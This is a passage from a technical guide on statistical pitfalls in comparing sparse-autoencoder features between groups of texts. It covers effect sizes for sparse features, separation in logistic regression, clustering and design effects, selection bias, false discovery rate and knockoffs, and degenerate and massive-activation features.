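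The odds ratio divides the odds of firing in one group, p1/(1 − p1), by the odds in the other, p0/(1 − p0). It suits rare features, for which a difference in rates is always small. A single zero count makes the ratio zero or infinite, so statisticians often add ½ to each of the four counts first. For 3 firings against 0, with 1,000 examples in each group, this gives (3.5 × 1,000.5)/(997.5 × 0.5), or 7.0. An approximate confidence interval can be calculated from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four corrected counts.

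| Firings per 1,000 texts | d | Difference in firing rate (95% interval) | Odds ratio with ½ added (95% interval) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 2.7 | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.82) | 80 (60 to 107) | 0.90 |
| 990 and 10 | 9.8 | 0.98 (0.968 to 0.986) | 8,900 (3,800 to 21,000) | 0.99 |
| 1,000 and 0 | infinite | 1.00 (0.995 to 1) | 4 million (79,000 to 200 million) | 1.00 |
| 3 and 0 | 0.08 | 0.003 (−0.001 to 0.009) | 7.0 (0.36 to 136) | 0.5015 |

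For the third feature, the corrected odds ratio of 4 million depends mostly on the ½ added to two empty cells, so the difference in rates and its AUROC are more useful. For the last feature, the odds ratio is more useful because its very wide interval shows that the data are compatible with both no effect and a strong one. All the intervals assume 1,000 independent texts per group.

Some papers use Cohen's h for proportions, which is 2·arcsin√p1 − 2·arcsin√p0. *In-Context Neurofeedback* uses it for the share of times a model reports a given label, and *Size Doesn't Matter* gives an h of 1.358 for a comparison of how many features two SAEs keep in use. Unlike d, h cannot exceed π (about 3.14). For the features in the first three rows, it is 1.9, 2.7 and 3.1. But its usual standard error, sqrt(1/n1 + 1/n2), is unreliable for rare events. For 3 firings against 0, h is 0.11 with an interval from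 0.02 to 0.20, which excludes zero even though chance alone would produce a split this uneven one time in four.

If a feature's activation strength varies, any single summary number combines how often the feature fires with how strongly it fires. Suppose one feature fires on 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, with an average active value of 5 in both. Another fires on 25% of each group, with average active values of 8 and 2. The difference in overall means is 1.5 for both features, and if active values have a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.66 for the first and 0.55 for the second. But the first feature detects something more common in the first group, whereas the second detects something equally common in both groups and fires more strongly in the first. The AUROC values, 0.65 and 0.53, only partly reflect this difference.

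Biologists face the same problem with gene activity in single cells, because a given gene is undetected in many cells and strongly active in others. *Differential detection workflows for multi-sample single-cell RNA-seq data* argues that comparing means misses such patterns, and it separately tests the share of cells in which a gene is detected. Finak, McDavid and colleagues (2015) introduced a well-known method in *MAST* that models both detection and level. *Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing* describes it as a logistic regression that predicts whether the gene is active at all, combined with a linear model with normally distributed errors that predicts its level in the cells where it is active. A likelihood-ratio test is then used to test whether the groups differ. *An evaluation of statistical differential analysis methods in single-cell RNA-seq data* compared five methods and recommends this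 one for data with a large proportion of zeros.

The two-part approach carries over to SAE features quite well. MAST can also adjust for the share of all genes detected in a cell, so that cells with more detected genes don't make every gene look different. For SAEs, the obvious counterpart is the number of features active on a text. Unlike a zero in the gene data, which may be a measurement failure, an SAE's zero is its actual output. Active SAE values may also be far from normally distributed, so the median and an AUROC among active texts are safer than a linear model. Comparing activation strength also requires enough firings in both groups, so it is impossible when a feature fires 3 times in one group and never in the other.

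*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar division within each text. It records a feature's maximum activation over the tokens and, separately, the share of tokens on which the feature fires. This share can take many values between 0 and 1, so it preserves variation that a yes-or-no record for the whole text would lose.

### Complete separation in logistic regression

Logistic regression, which would predict the group from the feature's value, doesn't avoid these problems when a threshold on that value divides the groups perfectly. The model sets the log-odds of belonging to the first group to β0 + β1·x, and fitting looks for the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. Under complete separation, no finite coefficients do this. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) gives a small example, with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 in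 one class and 60, 70, 80 and 90 in the other. With the midpoint fixed at 50, the joint probability of the observed labels is 0.36 at β1 = 0.1, 0.987 at 0.5 and 0.9999 at 1, and it keeps rising as the slope gets steeper.

Software stops partway and prints a finite number. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) illustrates this with a survey of 659 people about trips to a lake in Texas. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had visited, but some visitors had not paid. This is quasi-complete separation, in which the predictor determines the outcome for only some of the cases. The regression gave the fee a coefficient of 15.98, which multiplies the odds of a visit by almost nine million. The standard error was 602.91 and the p-value was 0.98. An analyst who looked only at the p-value might conclude that the fee was unimportant.

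The same separation that makes a t-statistic enormous can therefore make the coefficient's test statistic close to zero. The symptoms of separation are also unreliable. When Rusch and colleagues changed the model so that the fee acted on the logarithm of the probability, the coefficient was an unremarkable 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08, and only the warnings during fitting suggested a problem. R's standard function printed no warning for the original model. By default, Stata drops the predictor and the observations involved, then fits the model to the remaining data. The dependable check is a linear program that searches directly for a separating direction, available in the R packages detectseparation and divoRce.

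More data does not necessarily prevent infinite estimates. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) found them in a related model with about 5.5 million observations and 37 predictors. Probes with more inputs than training texts almost always have the same problem, because they can separate even randomly labelled groups.

Firth's correction keeps the estimates finite. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, it maximises

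log L(β) + ½·log det I(β),

where I(β) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the data determine the coefficients. As the slope grows, the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, the information shrinks towards zero and the added term falls without limit, so the maximum lies at a finite slope. *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) explains that this amounts to using a standard prior, Jeffreys' prior, as the penalty. The estimates are also typically smaller than the uncorrected ones where those are finite, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) notes. For a single binary feature, the correction is identical to adding ½ to each of the four counts, so the feature that fires on 1,000 texts against 0 gets a coefficient of ln(4 million), or 15.2.

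The correction works for one or a few features. With more inputs than texts, the information matrix has a determinant of zero, so the formula fails and probes need a ridge penalty on the squared coefficients instead. Scikit-learn's logistic regression, a common choice for probes, applies one by default. Its coefficients are always finite, but when the classes are separated, their size depends on the strength of the penalty, so it would be a mistake to read them as effect sizes.

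Separation is a problem for estimating coefficients but, as Rusch and colleagues stress, not in itself a fault in the model or the data. They advise against removing the predictor responsible, and list increasing the sample as a remedy when the separation arises by chance in a small sample. If there are no exceptions among 50 texts per group, the true rate of exceptions in each group could still be about 6%. At that rate, a binary feature would have a d of 3.7 and an AUROC of 0.94, compared with an infinite d and an AUROC of 1 in the sample.

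## Counting independent observations and correcting for feature selection

### Tokens from one text

The t-statistics and intervals above assume that observations are independent, meaning that within a group, one value carries no information about another. Tokens from one text break this assumption. They share a subject, an author and a style, and each token's vector depends on the tokens before it. A feature that responds to legal language will be active throughout a contract and inactive throughout a recipe, so 500 tokens of the contract are closer to one observation than to 500.

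Biologists call it pseudoreplication when repeated measurements of the same subject are mistakenly counted as independent observations. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates this with ten measurements on each of two rats from a population with a true mean of 50. A t-test on all 20 values gives a t of −7.75 and a p-value below one in a million, which wrongly rules out 50. A t-test on the two rats' averages gives a t of −2.07 and a p-value of 0.29. Measuring the same two rats more often would make the first result look more certain without adding any information about other rats.

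The size of the error follows from the variance of an average. Suppose each text has m tokens, each value has variance σ², and any two tokens of the same text have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ², all divided by m², which comes to

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the tokens were independent, the formula would reduce to its first factor. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Standard errors are multiplied by the square root of the design effect, and t is divided by the same amount.

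For example, a test on 200 texts of 500 tokens each, half in each group, might give a t of 300 if it treats all 100,000 tokens as independent. With a within-text correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.2, or about 101. Dividing t by the square root of the design effect, about 10, reduces it to about 30.

| Correlation within a text | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent tokens | t after correction |
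|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 16,700 | 123 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 3,900 | 59 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 990 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 251 | 400 | 19 |
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 13 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 cuts t by more than half. At a correlation of 0.2, a text counts as at most 1/0.2 = 5 independent tokens, however long it is. With a design effect of 101, a feature that doesn't differ between the groups would pass the usual 5% significance test about 85% of the time.

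The formula is an approximation, since it assumes that texts are equally long and that neighbouring tokens are as correlated as distant ones. The correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between texts. It has to be calculated within each group, because pooling the groups counts the difference between them as similarity within texts. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, reports a design effect of 3.83 within groups and 5.35 after pooling. This error grows with the effect size. In the example above, pooling would raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.58 and the design effect to 290, and lower t from 30 to 18.

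### Texts from one template

Reducing each text to one value removes the dependence between tokens, but the texts themselves are often correlated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that benchmark builders generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, and that responses within a family resemble each other. If each group has 100 texts from five templates, 20 per template, and the correlation within a template is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so each group is equivalent to between nine and ten independent texts.

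This applies when every template belongs to only one group. If each template supplies texts to both groups, for example by changing one word, the effect of the shared wording cancels out, which makes the comparison more precise. The right analysis is then to take the difference within each template and test whether the average difference is zero. *Who Gets Named* treated its comparisons between models this way, because every model had answered every prompt, and warns that correcting with a design effect would have shifted the result in the wrong direction.

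Texts also share authors, websites and topics, and almost any grouping shows some correlation. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the choice of unit should depend on how the researcher sampled the texts and at what level the condition varies, not on correlation alone. If someone picked 20 templates out of many possible ones and wants to draw conclusions about the rest, the template is the unit. If the groups differ only in their system prompt, the system prompt is the unit and each group has one observation. Lazic describes the same design with one treated rat, one untreated rat and 100 cells from each. Two rats are never identical, so with enough cells the difference will always be significant. No formula can correct for this, so the researcher needs several wordings of each instruction.

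### Clustered standard errors and resampling

Averaging down to one value per independent unit is the simplest remedy and usually good enough. Where units differ a lot in size, or the researcher wants to keep the individual values, clustered standard errors do the same job. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula for a mean over n values:

SE_clustered = sqrt( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ).

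Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the mean, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different values from the same cluster. The standard error grows if values from the same text tend to lie on the same side of the mean, because the products of their deviations are then positive. If values within a text are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula gives the ordinary standard error. For two groups that share no clusters, the standard error of the difference between their means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

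*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for this method. It warns that with only 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, also works for d and AUROC. Within each group, the researcher draws templates at random with replacement, as many as the group originally had, and keeps all the texts from each template drawn. The researcher then recomputes the statistic and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recomputed values. This method is also unreliable with few clusters. For example, five templates allow only 126 different resamples.

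Resampling at too low a level makes results look more stable than they are. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ranked about 32,000 SAE features on 4,000 completions from Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, 100 for each of 40 prompts. When they resampled the completions 500 times, the top feature's rank had a 95% interval of first to second place. That shows the ranking would hold for another batch of completions from the same prompts, but not whether it would hold for 40 new prompts.

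None of these corrections makes d smaller. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, repeated its analyses with clustered standard errors and got the same coefficients, though several small ones were no longer significant. In the example with 100,000 tokens, d stays at 1.9 when t falls from 300 to 30. Averaging the tokens of each text gives the same t of 30 but raises d to 4.2, because averaging removes most of the variation within texts. Both values of d are correct, but the first describes how well the feature separates tokens and the second how well it separates texts, so a report of d should name the unit.

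### The largest of 65,536 null features

Researchers rarely compute d for a single feature chosen in advance. They usually report the feature with the largest d among many thousands, and that d is large even if none of the features is related to the property.

For a null feature, one with no true difference between the groups, the observed difference divided by its standard error roughly follows a standard normal curve. A single draw seldom exceeds 2, but the largest of 65,536 independent draws is about 4.3 on average. With 20 texts per group, the standard error of d near zero is sqrt(2/20), or 0.32, so noise alone would give the top null feature a d of about 4.3 × 0.32 = 1.4, a very large effect by the usual benchmarks.

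This calculation treats the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from the same texts adds only a little with 20 texts per group but a great deal with fewer:

| Texts per group | Typical d of the best of 65,536 null features |
|---|---|
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |

These are medians for independent features with normally distributed values. SAE features are correlated, which lowers the maximum somewhat. They are also sparse, which can raise the maximum when samples are very small. A feature that fires at random on 10% of texts has a 0.07% chance of firing on all three texts of one group and none of the other. Among 65,536 such features, about 48 would separate the groups perfectly, with an infinite d.

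Selection can easily produce a d of 10 with a handful of independent texts, but cannot with hundreds. The total number of texts is a poor guide to how many are independent. If 100 texts per group come from three templates, and a feature's value depends almost entirely on the template, the first row of the table applies.

Trying several layers and reduction rules also adds candidates, but the expected maximum grows slowly. Searching 30 layers with three rules each raises it from 4.3 to at most 5.2 standard errors. With as many features and texts as Ma and colleagues used, the best null feature would have a d of about 0.18, so selection explains little of the effects they found. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment, the largest difference in mean activation was 31.55, compared with an average of 1.43 when they shuffled the group labels.

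### Using the same texts twice

Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a feature has a true d of 0.8 and the researcher, with 20 texts per group, reports only features with an observed d above 1.4. The feature passes only when chance has pushed its observed d up, and in those cases the observed d averages about 1.5, almost twice the true value.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes circular analysis, or "double dipping", as using the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. In its example, a population of neurons shows no overall response to a manipulation. The researchers then group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some of those neurons were quiet only by chance during the first measurement, so their measured activity would have risen without the manipulation.

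Brain imaging researchers had a public dispute about the same error. *Personality influences the neural responses to viewing facial expressions of emotion* summarises the argument of Vul and colleagues, who called the published correlations between personality and brain activity "puzzlingly high". Many studies had picked the small regions of the scan where the correlation passed a threshold, then reported the correlation in those regions from the same scans.

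The remedy is to choose the feature on one set of texts and compute d on another. With 20 new texts per group, the best null feature's d will average zero and mostly fall between −0.6 and 0.6. A real effect will keep its true size on average. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* uses 7,063 prompts to choose features and 1,755 others for every estimate.

The split has to come before any choice that depends on the labels, including the choice of layer and reduction rule. It also has to keep each cluster on one side. If texts from one template end up on both sides, a feature that responds to the template's wording will do equally well on the second set, and the check will appear to confirm a false result.

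### False discovery rate

A researcher may want a whole list of features, not just the best one. If none of 65,536 features has a real effect, a test at the 5% significance level will still pass about 3,300 of them. The same problem appeared in 2009, when neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and the standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the analysis had not corrected for the number of regions tested.

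The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the significance level by the number of tests, here giving 0.00000076. This limits the chance of even one false positive but misses many real features. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR at level q by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k·q/m, and selecting the features with the k smallest p-values.

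Suppose q is 0.1 and the procedure selects 500 of 65,536 features. The p-value cutoff is then 500 × 0.1/65,536, or about 0.00076. If all the features were null, about 50 would have p-values below that cutoff by chance, which is 10% of the 500 selected.

The calculation depends on correct p-values. If the researcher treats tokens as independent and the true design effect is 101, the procedure will select more than four in five null features, even though it is meant to limit false discoveries to at most one in ten. Correlated features can also be a problem. *Whiteout* (2021) notes that for regression coefficients, nobody has shown that the standard procedure controls the FDR unless the predictors are uncorrelated.

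### Knockoffs

The knockoff method avoids p-values by comparing each feature with an artificial counterpart. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) introduced it for linear regression with more observations than features. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extended it with a version called Model-X, which allows any relation between features and label, provided the analyst knows how the features themselves are distributed.

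The analyst generates a synthetic copy of each feature without looking at the labels. The copies must imitate the originals so well that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. In particular, the copy of a useless feature must be as correlated with the useful features as the original is. Otherwise it would be too easy to beat. The analyst then fits one model to originals and copies together, measures the importance of each, for instance by the size of its coefficient, and subtracts:

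W = importance of the feature − importance of its copy.

For a null feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many null features lie above t. The method selects all features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Exact duplicates would satisfy the swapping condition but make every W zero, so the copies also have to differ from the originals as much as the condition allows.

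"Null" has a narrower meaning in a knockoff analysis than in a comparison of means. A feature is null if it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known. Two features that both respond to the word "terrible" might each have a large d for negative reviews, but each may add little once the other is known, so the analysis can select neither.

### The 2025 knockoff study of SAE features

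In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, using 4,096 movie-review excerpts labeled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation from a layer 3 SAE with 32,768 features. Enkhbayar then generated copies of them from a multivariate normal distribution and measured importance by logistic regression with a penalty that pushes coefficients to zero. At a target FDR of 0.1, the method selected 129 features, or 25% of the 512, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula above implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

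Enkhbayar reports a d of 1.79 between the W values of selected and rejected features as evidence of "large and meaningful separation". This is circular, because the selected features are by definition those with the highest W. Drawing 512 values from a single normal distribution, calling the top quarter "selected" and computing d in the same way gives about 2.7.

A rejected feature may be redundant, or its effect may be too weak to detect in this sample, so rejection does not justify the paper's conclusion that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations. Some null features should also have negative W, and the method uses them to count false positives, so a very negative W does not justify the paper's conclusion that a feature is actively misleading.

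The guarantee that the list of 129 features has an FDR of at most 10% depends on how well the copies imitate the original features. The ten highest-ranked features were inactive on between 26% and 95% of the excerpts. A normal distribution almost never produces an exact zero, and it produces negative values, which SAE features do not have. The copies are therefore easy to tell from the originals, so the swapping condition fails. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested a similar case, with sparse variables that were weakly correlated but strongly dependent. Copies that matched only the means and covariances failed to control the FDR, while copies from a neural network trained to imitate the full distribution succeeded. *Knockoffs for the Mass* (Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) likewise found that the guarantee can fail in simple settings when the model of the features is too crude, and it proposes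 mixtures of normal distributions as a more flexible choice.

Small errors in the knockoff copies can raise the FDR only slightly. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) proves that, for a target of q, the FDR is at most q·e^ε plus the probability that the mismatch for some null feature exceeds ε. The mismatch is a log-likelihood ratio between the true and assumed distributions, summed over all texts. If it almost surely stays below 0.5 for every null feature, a target of 0.1 guarantees an FDR of at most about 0.165. The proof requires both distributions to allow the same set of values, so it doesn't cover a feature with many exact zeros under a normal model.

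They also treat the assumed distribution as fixed in advance, whereas Enkhbayar estimated the covariances from the same 4,096 excerpts he used for selection. *ARK* (2023) lists estimating the distribution from separate data among the main assumptions of the earlier theory and develops an alternative analysis. In practice, separate data is easy to obtain because estimating the covariances requires only unlabelled reviews. The theory also assumes independent texts, so using several excerpts from one review would bring back the clustering problem.

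These objections show that the 10% is not guaranteed, though they don't show that the 129 features are wrong. A simulation could estimate the actual FDR. The researcher picks 50 of the 512 features, generates artificial labels from those 50 alone, runs the whole procedure and calculates the fraction of selected features that are not among the 50. Averaging this fraction over many runs with different features and random seeds estimates the FDR for these activations and these copies, including any error from the normal approximation.

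## Features that fire always, almost never, or only at the first token

Held-out texts and corrected p-values protect against chance differences, but not against a feature that differs between the groups in every sample for a trivial reason, such as text length or the first word. Degenerate features are the most prone to such differences. These are features that are almost always on, almost never on, constant, or more dependent on a token's position than on its content.

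### Always-on and near-dead features

An always-on feature is above zero on almost every token, so its firing rate is close to 1 in both groups and only its strength can differ. Averaging over tokens can turn a tiny difference in strength into a very large effect size. Suppose the feature averages 51 on one group's tokens and 50 on the other's, with a standard deviation of 5. Across tokens, d is 0.2. If each text has 500 tokens that vary independently, the text averages have a standard deviation of 5/√500, or 0.22, and d rises to 4.5. A correlation of only 0.01 between tokens of the same text would lower d to 1.8. A 2% shift could come from anything that affects a whole text, including line breaks or capital letters.

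Taking the maximum instead makes the result depend on text length again, as noted earlier. For normally distributed values, comparing texts of 500 tokens with texts of 50 gives a d of about 1.9 even if the feature is unrelated to their content.

A near-dead feature fires on perhaps a few tokens in a million. Its d is small, but the ratio of its firing rates can be infinite, as in the example of 3 firings against 0. Standardising can also produce a large number. If a feature fires on only one of 2,000 texts, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives that firing a score of √1,999, or 44.7, however weak it was. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a near-dead feature among the meaningless ones that a sound test should reject.

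A feature that almost never fires on ordinary text can fire on every text in one group. If it normally fires on one token in 100,000, it should fire on fewer than one in 1,000 texts of 64 tokens. If it fires on all 1,000 texts in a group, those texts share something rare, which could be the concept or could equally be a header that the researcher pasted into each prompt.

### Features that depend on position

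Some features rise steadily with a token's position in the text. Suppose one increases by 0.1 per token, and the researcher reads it at the last token. If the texts average about 60 tokens in one group and 90 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 tokens in each, the feature averages 6 and 9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. This gives a d of 15, which reflects only the difference in text length.

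A feature that fires only at the first token can also measure text length. Many tokenizers put the same start token before every text, and because no other token precedes it, its vector is identical each time. Suppose a feature has the value 2,000 there and zero everywhere else. Its mean over a text of n tokens is 2,000/n, which is 100 for 20 tokens and 50 for 40. If one group of texts averages 20 tokens and the other 40, with a standard deviation of one token in each, d is about 14.

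When we take the maximum over tokens, the same feature has the value 2,000 for every text and shows no difference between the groups. This can hide a real effect. If the feature also responded to dishonesty with values around 5, the maximum would still be 2,000. If the tokenizer adds no start token, the first token is the text's opening word. When all texts in one group open with "Honestly" and all texts in the other open with "The", the feature's value is constant within each group, and d is infinite or undefined, as described earlier for template tokens.

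### Massive activations

Values in the thousands at the first token are not unusual. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how they arise. An early layer adds a very large number to a few entries of certain tokens' vectors, often the first token's. Because later layers only add to the running total, the large number usually persists through the middle of the model. Attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, then direct much of their attention to the tokens with the large number. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so these tokens probably give it somewhere harmless to put its attention when no earlier token is relevant.

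A few such tokens can account for most of a layer's variance. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 3,000 along some direction and the rest have zero. By the formula for an on-off feature, the variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or 89,100. If the variance along all other directions totals 3,600, this direction accounts for 96% of the layer's variance.

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. In Pythia-160M, its share was 5% at the input, 59% after the third layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In untrained copies of the same model, it stayed between about 4% and 5%, so training produces the dominant direction.

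### Why important features fail to recur

Delisle and Tan mainly wanted to know whether two SAEs trained on the same model find the same important features. They measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recording how much worse the model predicted the next token. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of some feature in the second SAE. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

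This happens because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in infinitely many ways, and each training run ends up with a different one. Suppose a token has a value of 1,000 along that direction. A single feature pointing exactly that way can reproduce this with a value of 1,000. So can two features that each point 60 degrees away from it, on opposite sides. If each has a value of 1,000, each contributes 500 along the dominant direction and 866 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. Most of the SAEs in the study used the Top-K rule, which limits how many features are active but not how large their values are, so training doesn't penalize the pair more than the single feature as long as the limit leaves room for both.

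This also explains why these features appear so important. Setting one of the two features to zero leaves the other's sideways part of 866 uncancelled, so the model receives a badly distorted vector. In a direct test on four models, removing only the sideways part of each top feature caused 88% to 100% of the original damage.

When comparing two groups of texts, the more serious problem is that many features can reflect the same difference. About 1.4% of the tokens in GPT-2 had exceptionally long vectors. On those tokens, an average of 63 of the 64 active features pointed partly along the dominant direction, compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens. If the groups contain different numbers of such tokens, a search could return dozens of features with a huge d that all reflect this one difference. Correlating the features' values across tokens would reveal the duplication because the values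 rise and fall together, but comparing the features' directions may not, since the two in the example are 120 degrees apart. Another useful check is to correlate a feature's value with the length of the token's vector. In Pythia-1.4B, the value along the dominant direction correlated with that length at more than 0.999.

### Excluding the first position

The obvious remedy is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan recomputed the dominant direction's share of the variance without it, on texts of up to 128 tokens:

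| Model | Share with all tokens | Share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Excluding the first position almost solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual start token. In Qwen, and in Llama without a start token, very large values also occur at later positions. For Gemma-2-2B, the share fell to 14.9% when all special tokens were also excluded, which suggests that the start token often wasn't in the first position, as would happen with left padding.

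Filtering tokens by vector length is therefore safer than filtering them by position. In Qwen3-8B-Base, dropping tokens with vectors more than five times the median length removed 0.8% of tokens and cut the dominant direction's share at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. A cutoff of 20 times the median worked equally well at layer 7 but removed nothing at layer 30, so the cutoff needs to be checked at each layer.

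This exclusion is necessary for some SAEs. The developers of Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Qwen models, left out extremely long vectors during training. When Delisle and Tan ran one of its layer 7 SAEs on all tokens, the squared error was slightly larger than if the SAE had output the average vector every time. Without the longest 0.8% of vectors, the error was 24% of the variance. Feature values at the excluded tokens are therefore meaningless, but the maximum over all tokens would probably come from one of them.

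### The remedy and its limits

Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the output afterwards. The language model still gets the signal it needs, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

For an existing SAE, they recommend excluding from the ranking every feature whose direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction. This excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The fixed cutoff is questionable for small models. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, a random direction would exceed it about 2.4% of the time, so many of the features it excluded there may be unrelated to massive activations. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, a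 random direction would almost never exceed it.

The problem also depends on the type of SAE. SAEs that penalise the total size of the feature values, like the one described at the start, favour the single-feature solution because its values add up to 1,000 instead of 2,000. In these SAEs, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in every model tested. Even with the dominant direction removed, between about a third and just over half of all features failed to recur.

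The study ranked features by importance, not by Cohen's d, so it does not show that massive activations produce false differences between groups of texts. One of its experiments suggests they usually don't. Classifiers that predicted sentiment, news topic or emotion from the dominant direction alone were right 38% to 40% of the time, averaged over four datasets, which is probably little better than guessing. Classifiers with access to the full activations reached 79% to 86%, and removing the dominant direction changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points. The dominant direction is likely to separate two groups only if they differ in length, opening token or formatting, as prompts written for an interpretability experiment often do.

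The first token also matters most in short prompts. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, the dominant direction accounted for 88% of the variance on texts of 128 tokens and 33% on passages of 2,049 tokens.

### What to inspect

Five simple checks reveal most degenerate features. They all require the values at every token, so the researcher should save those values before reducing each text to one number.

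| Check | Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct values per group | One value for 1,000 texts | The reading comes from a start token or a fixed part of the template |
| | About as many values as templates | The value depends on the template and not on what fills it |
| Histogram, with zeros shown apart | No zeros and one narrow peak | Always-on feature |
| | A few values hundreds of times larger than the rest | Massive activations |
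| Firing rate per group | Close to 1 in both | Any difference is in strength alone |
| | A handful of firings in total | Near-dead feature, with too little data for a conclusion |
| | High in one group, almost zero in the other and in general text | The concept, or a rare string that the group shares |
| Position of the maximum | First position in nearly every text | First-token feature |
| | A fixed distance from the end | Closing part of the template |
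| | Scattered | Content |
| Share of activation from the top tokens | One or two tokens supply most of it | Detector for a word or punctuation mark |

Rounding away the numerical noise described earlier helps with the first check. In the histogram, the zeros need a separate bar or a printed count, because on a shared scale they can make the other bars too short to read. A logarithmic axis for the remaining values keeps massive activations from squeezing the rest into one bin.

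The position check needs a baseline. In texts of 64 tokens, a feature with no position preference would peak at the first token in about 16 of 1,000 texts. A count of 990 is therefore conclusive evidence of a preference, but a count of 40 may only mean that the texts often open with a relevant word. Positions should be counted from both ends, because a template's closing tokens are at different distances from the start in texts of different lengths.

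To find the share from the top tokens, the researcher adds up the feature's activation for each distinct token, then divides the sum of the largest totals by the feature's total activation. If "wait" supplies 80% of the activation of a supposed reasoning feature, how often each group contains that word may explain the difference between the groups. A high share is expected for some features, such as a semicolon feature, which should get nearly all its activation from semicolons.

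### Frequency filters

With thousands of features to check, many researchers first discard those that fire too often or too rarely. *ContextBench* dropped features active on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%, to avoid "always-on or never-on cases" that would be hard to interpret.

Such cutoffs do not transfer from one SAE to another. The average firing rate is the number of features active on each token divided by the total number of features. It is about 0.5% for an SAE with 80 active features out of 16,384, and 0.03% for one with 35 out of 131,072. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained, 64 of 3,072 features were active on each token, an average firing rate of 2.1%, so a 2% limit would have discarded ordinary features. *ContextBench* used a different cutoff for each of its two SAE families, counting a feature as dense above 0.5% in the smaller and above 0.061% in the larger.

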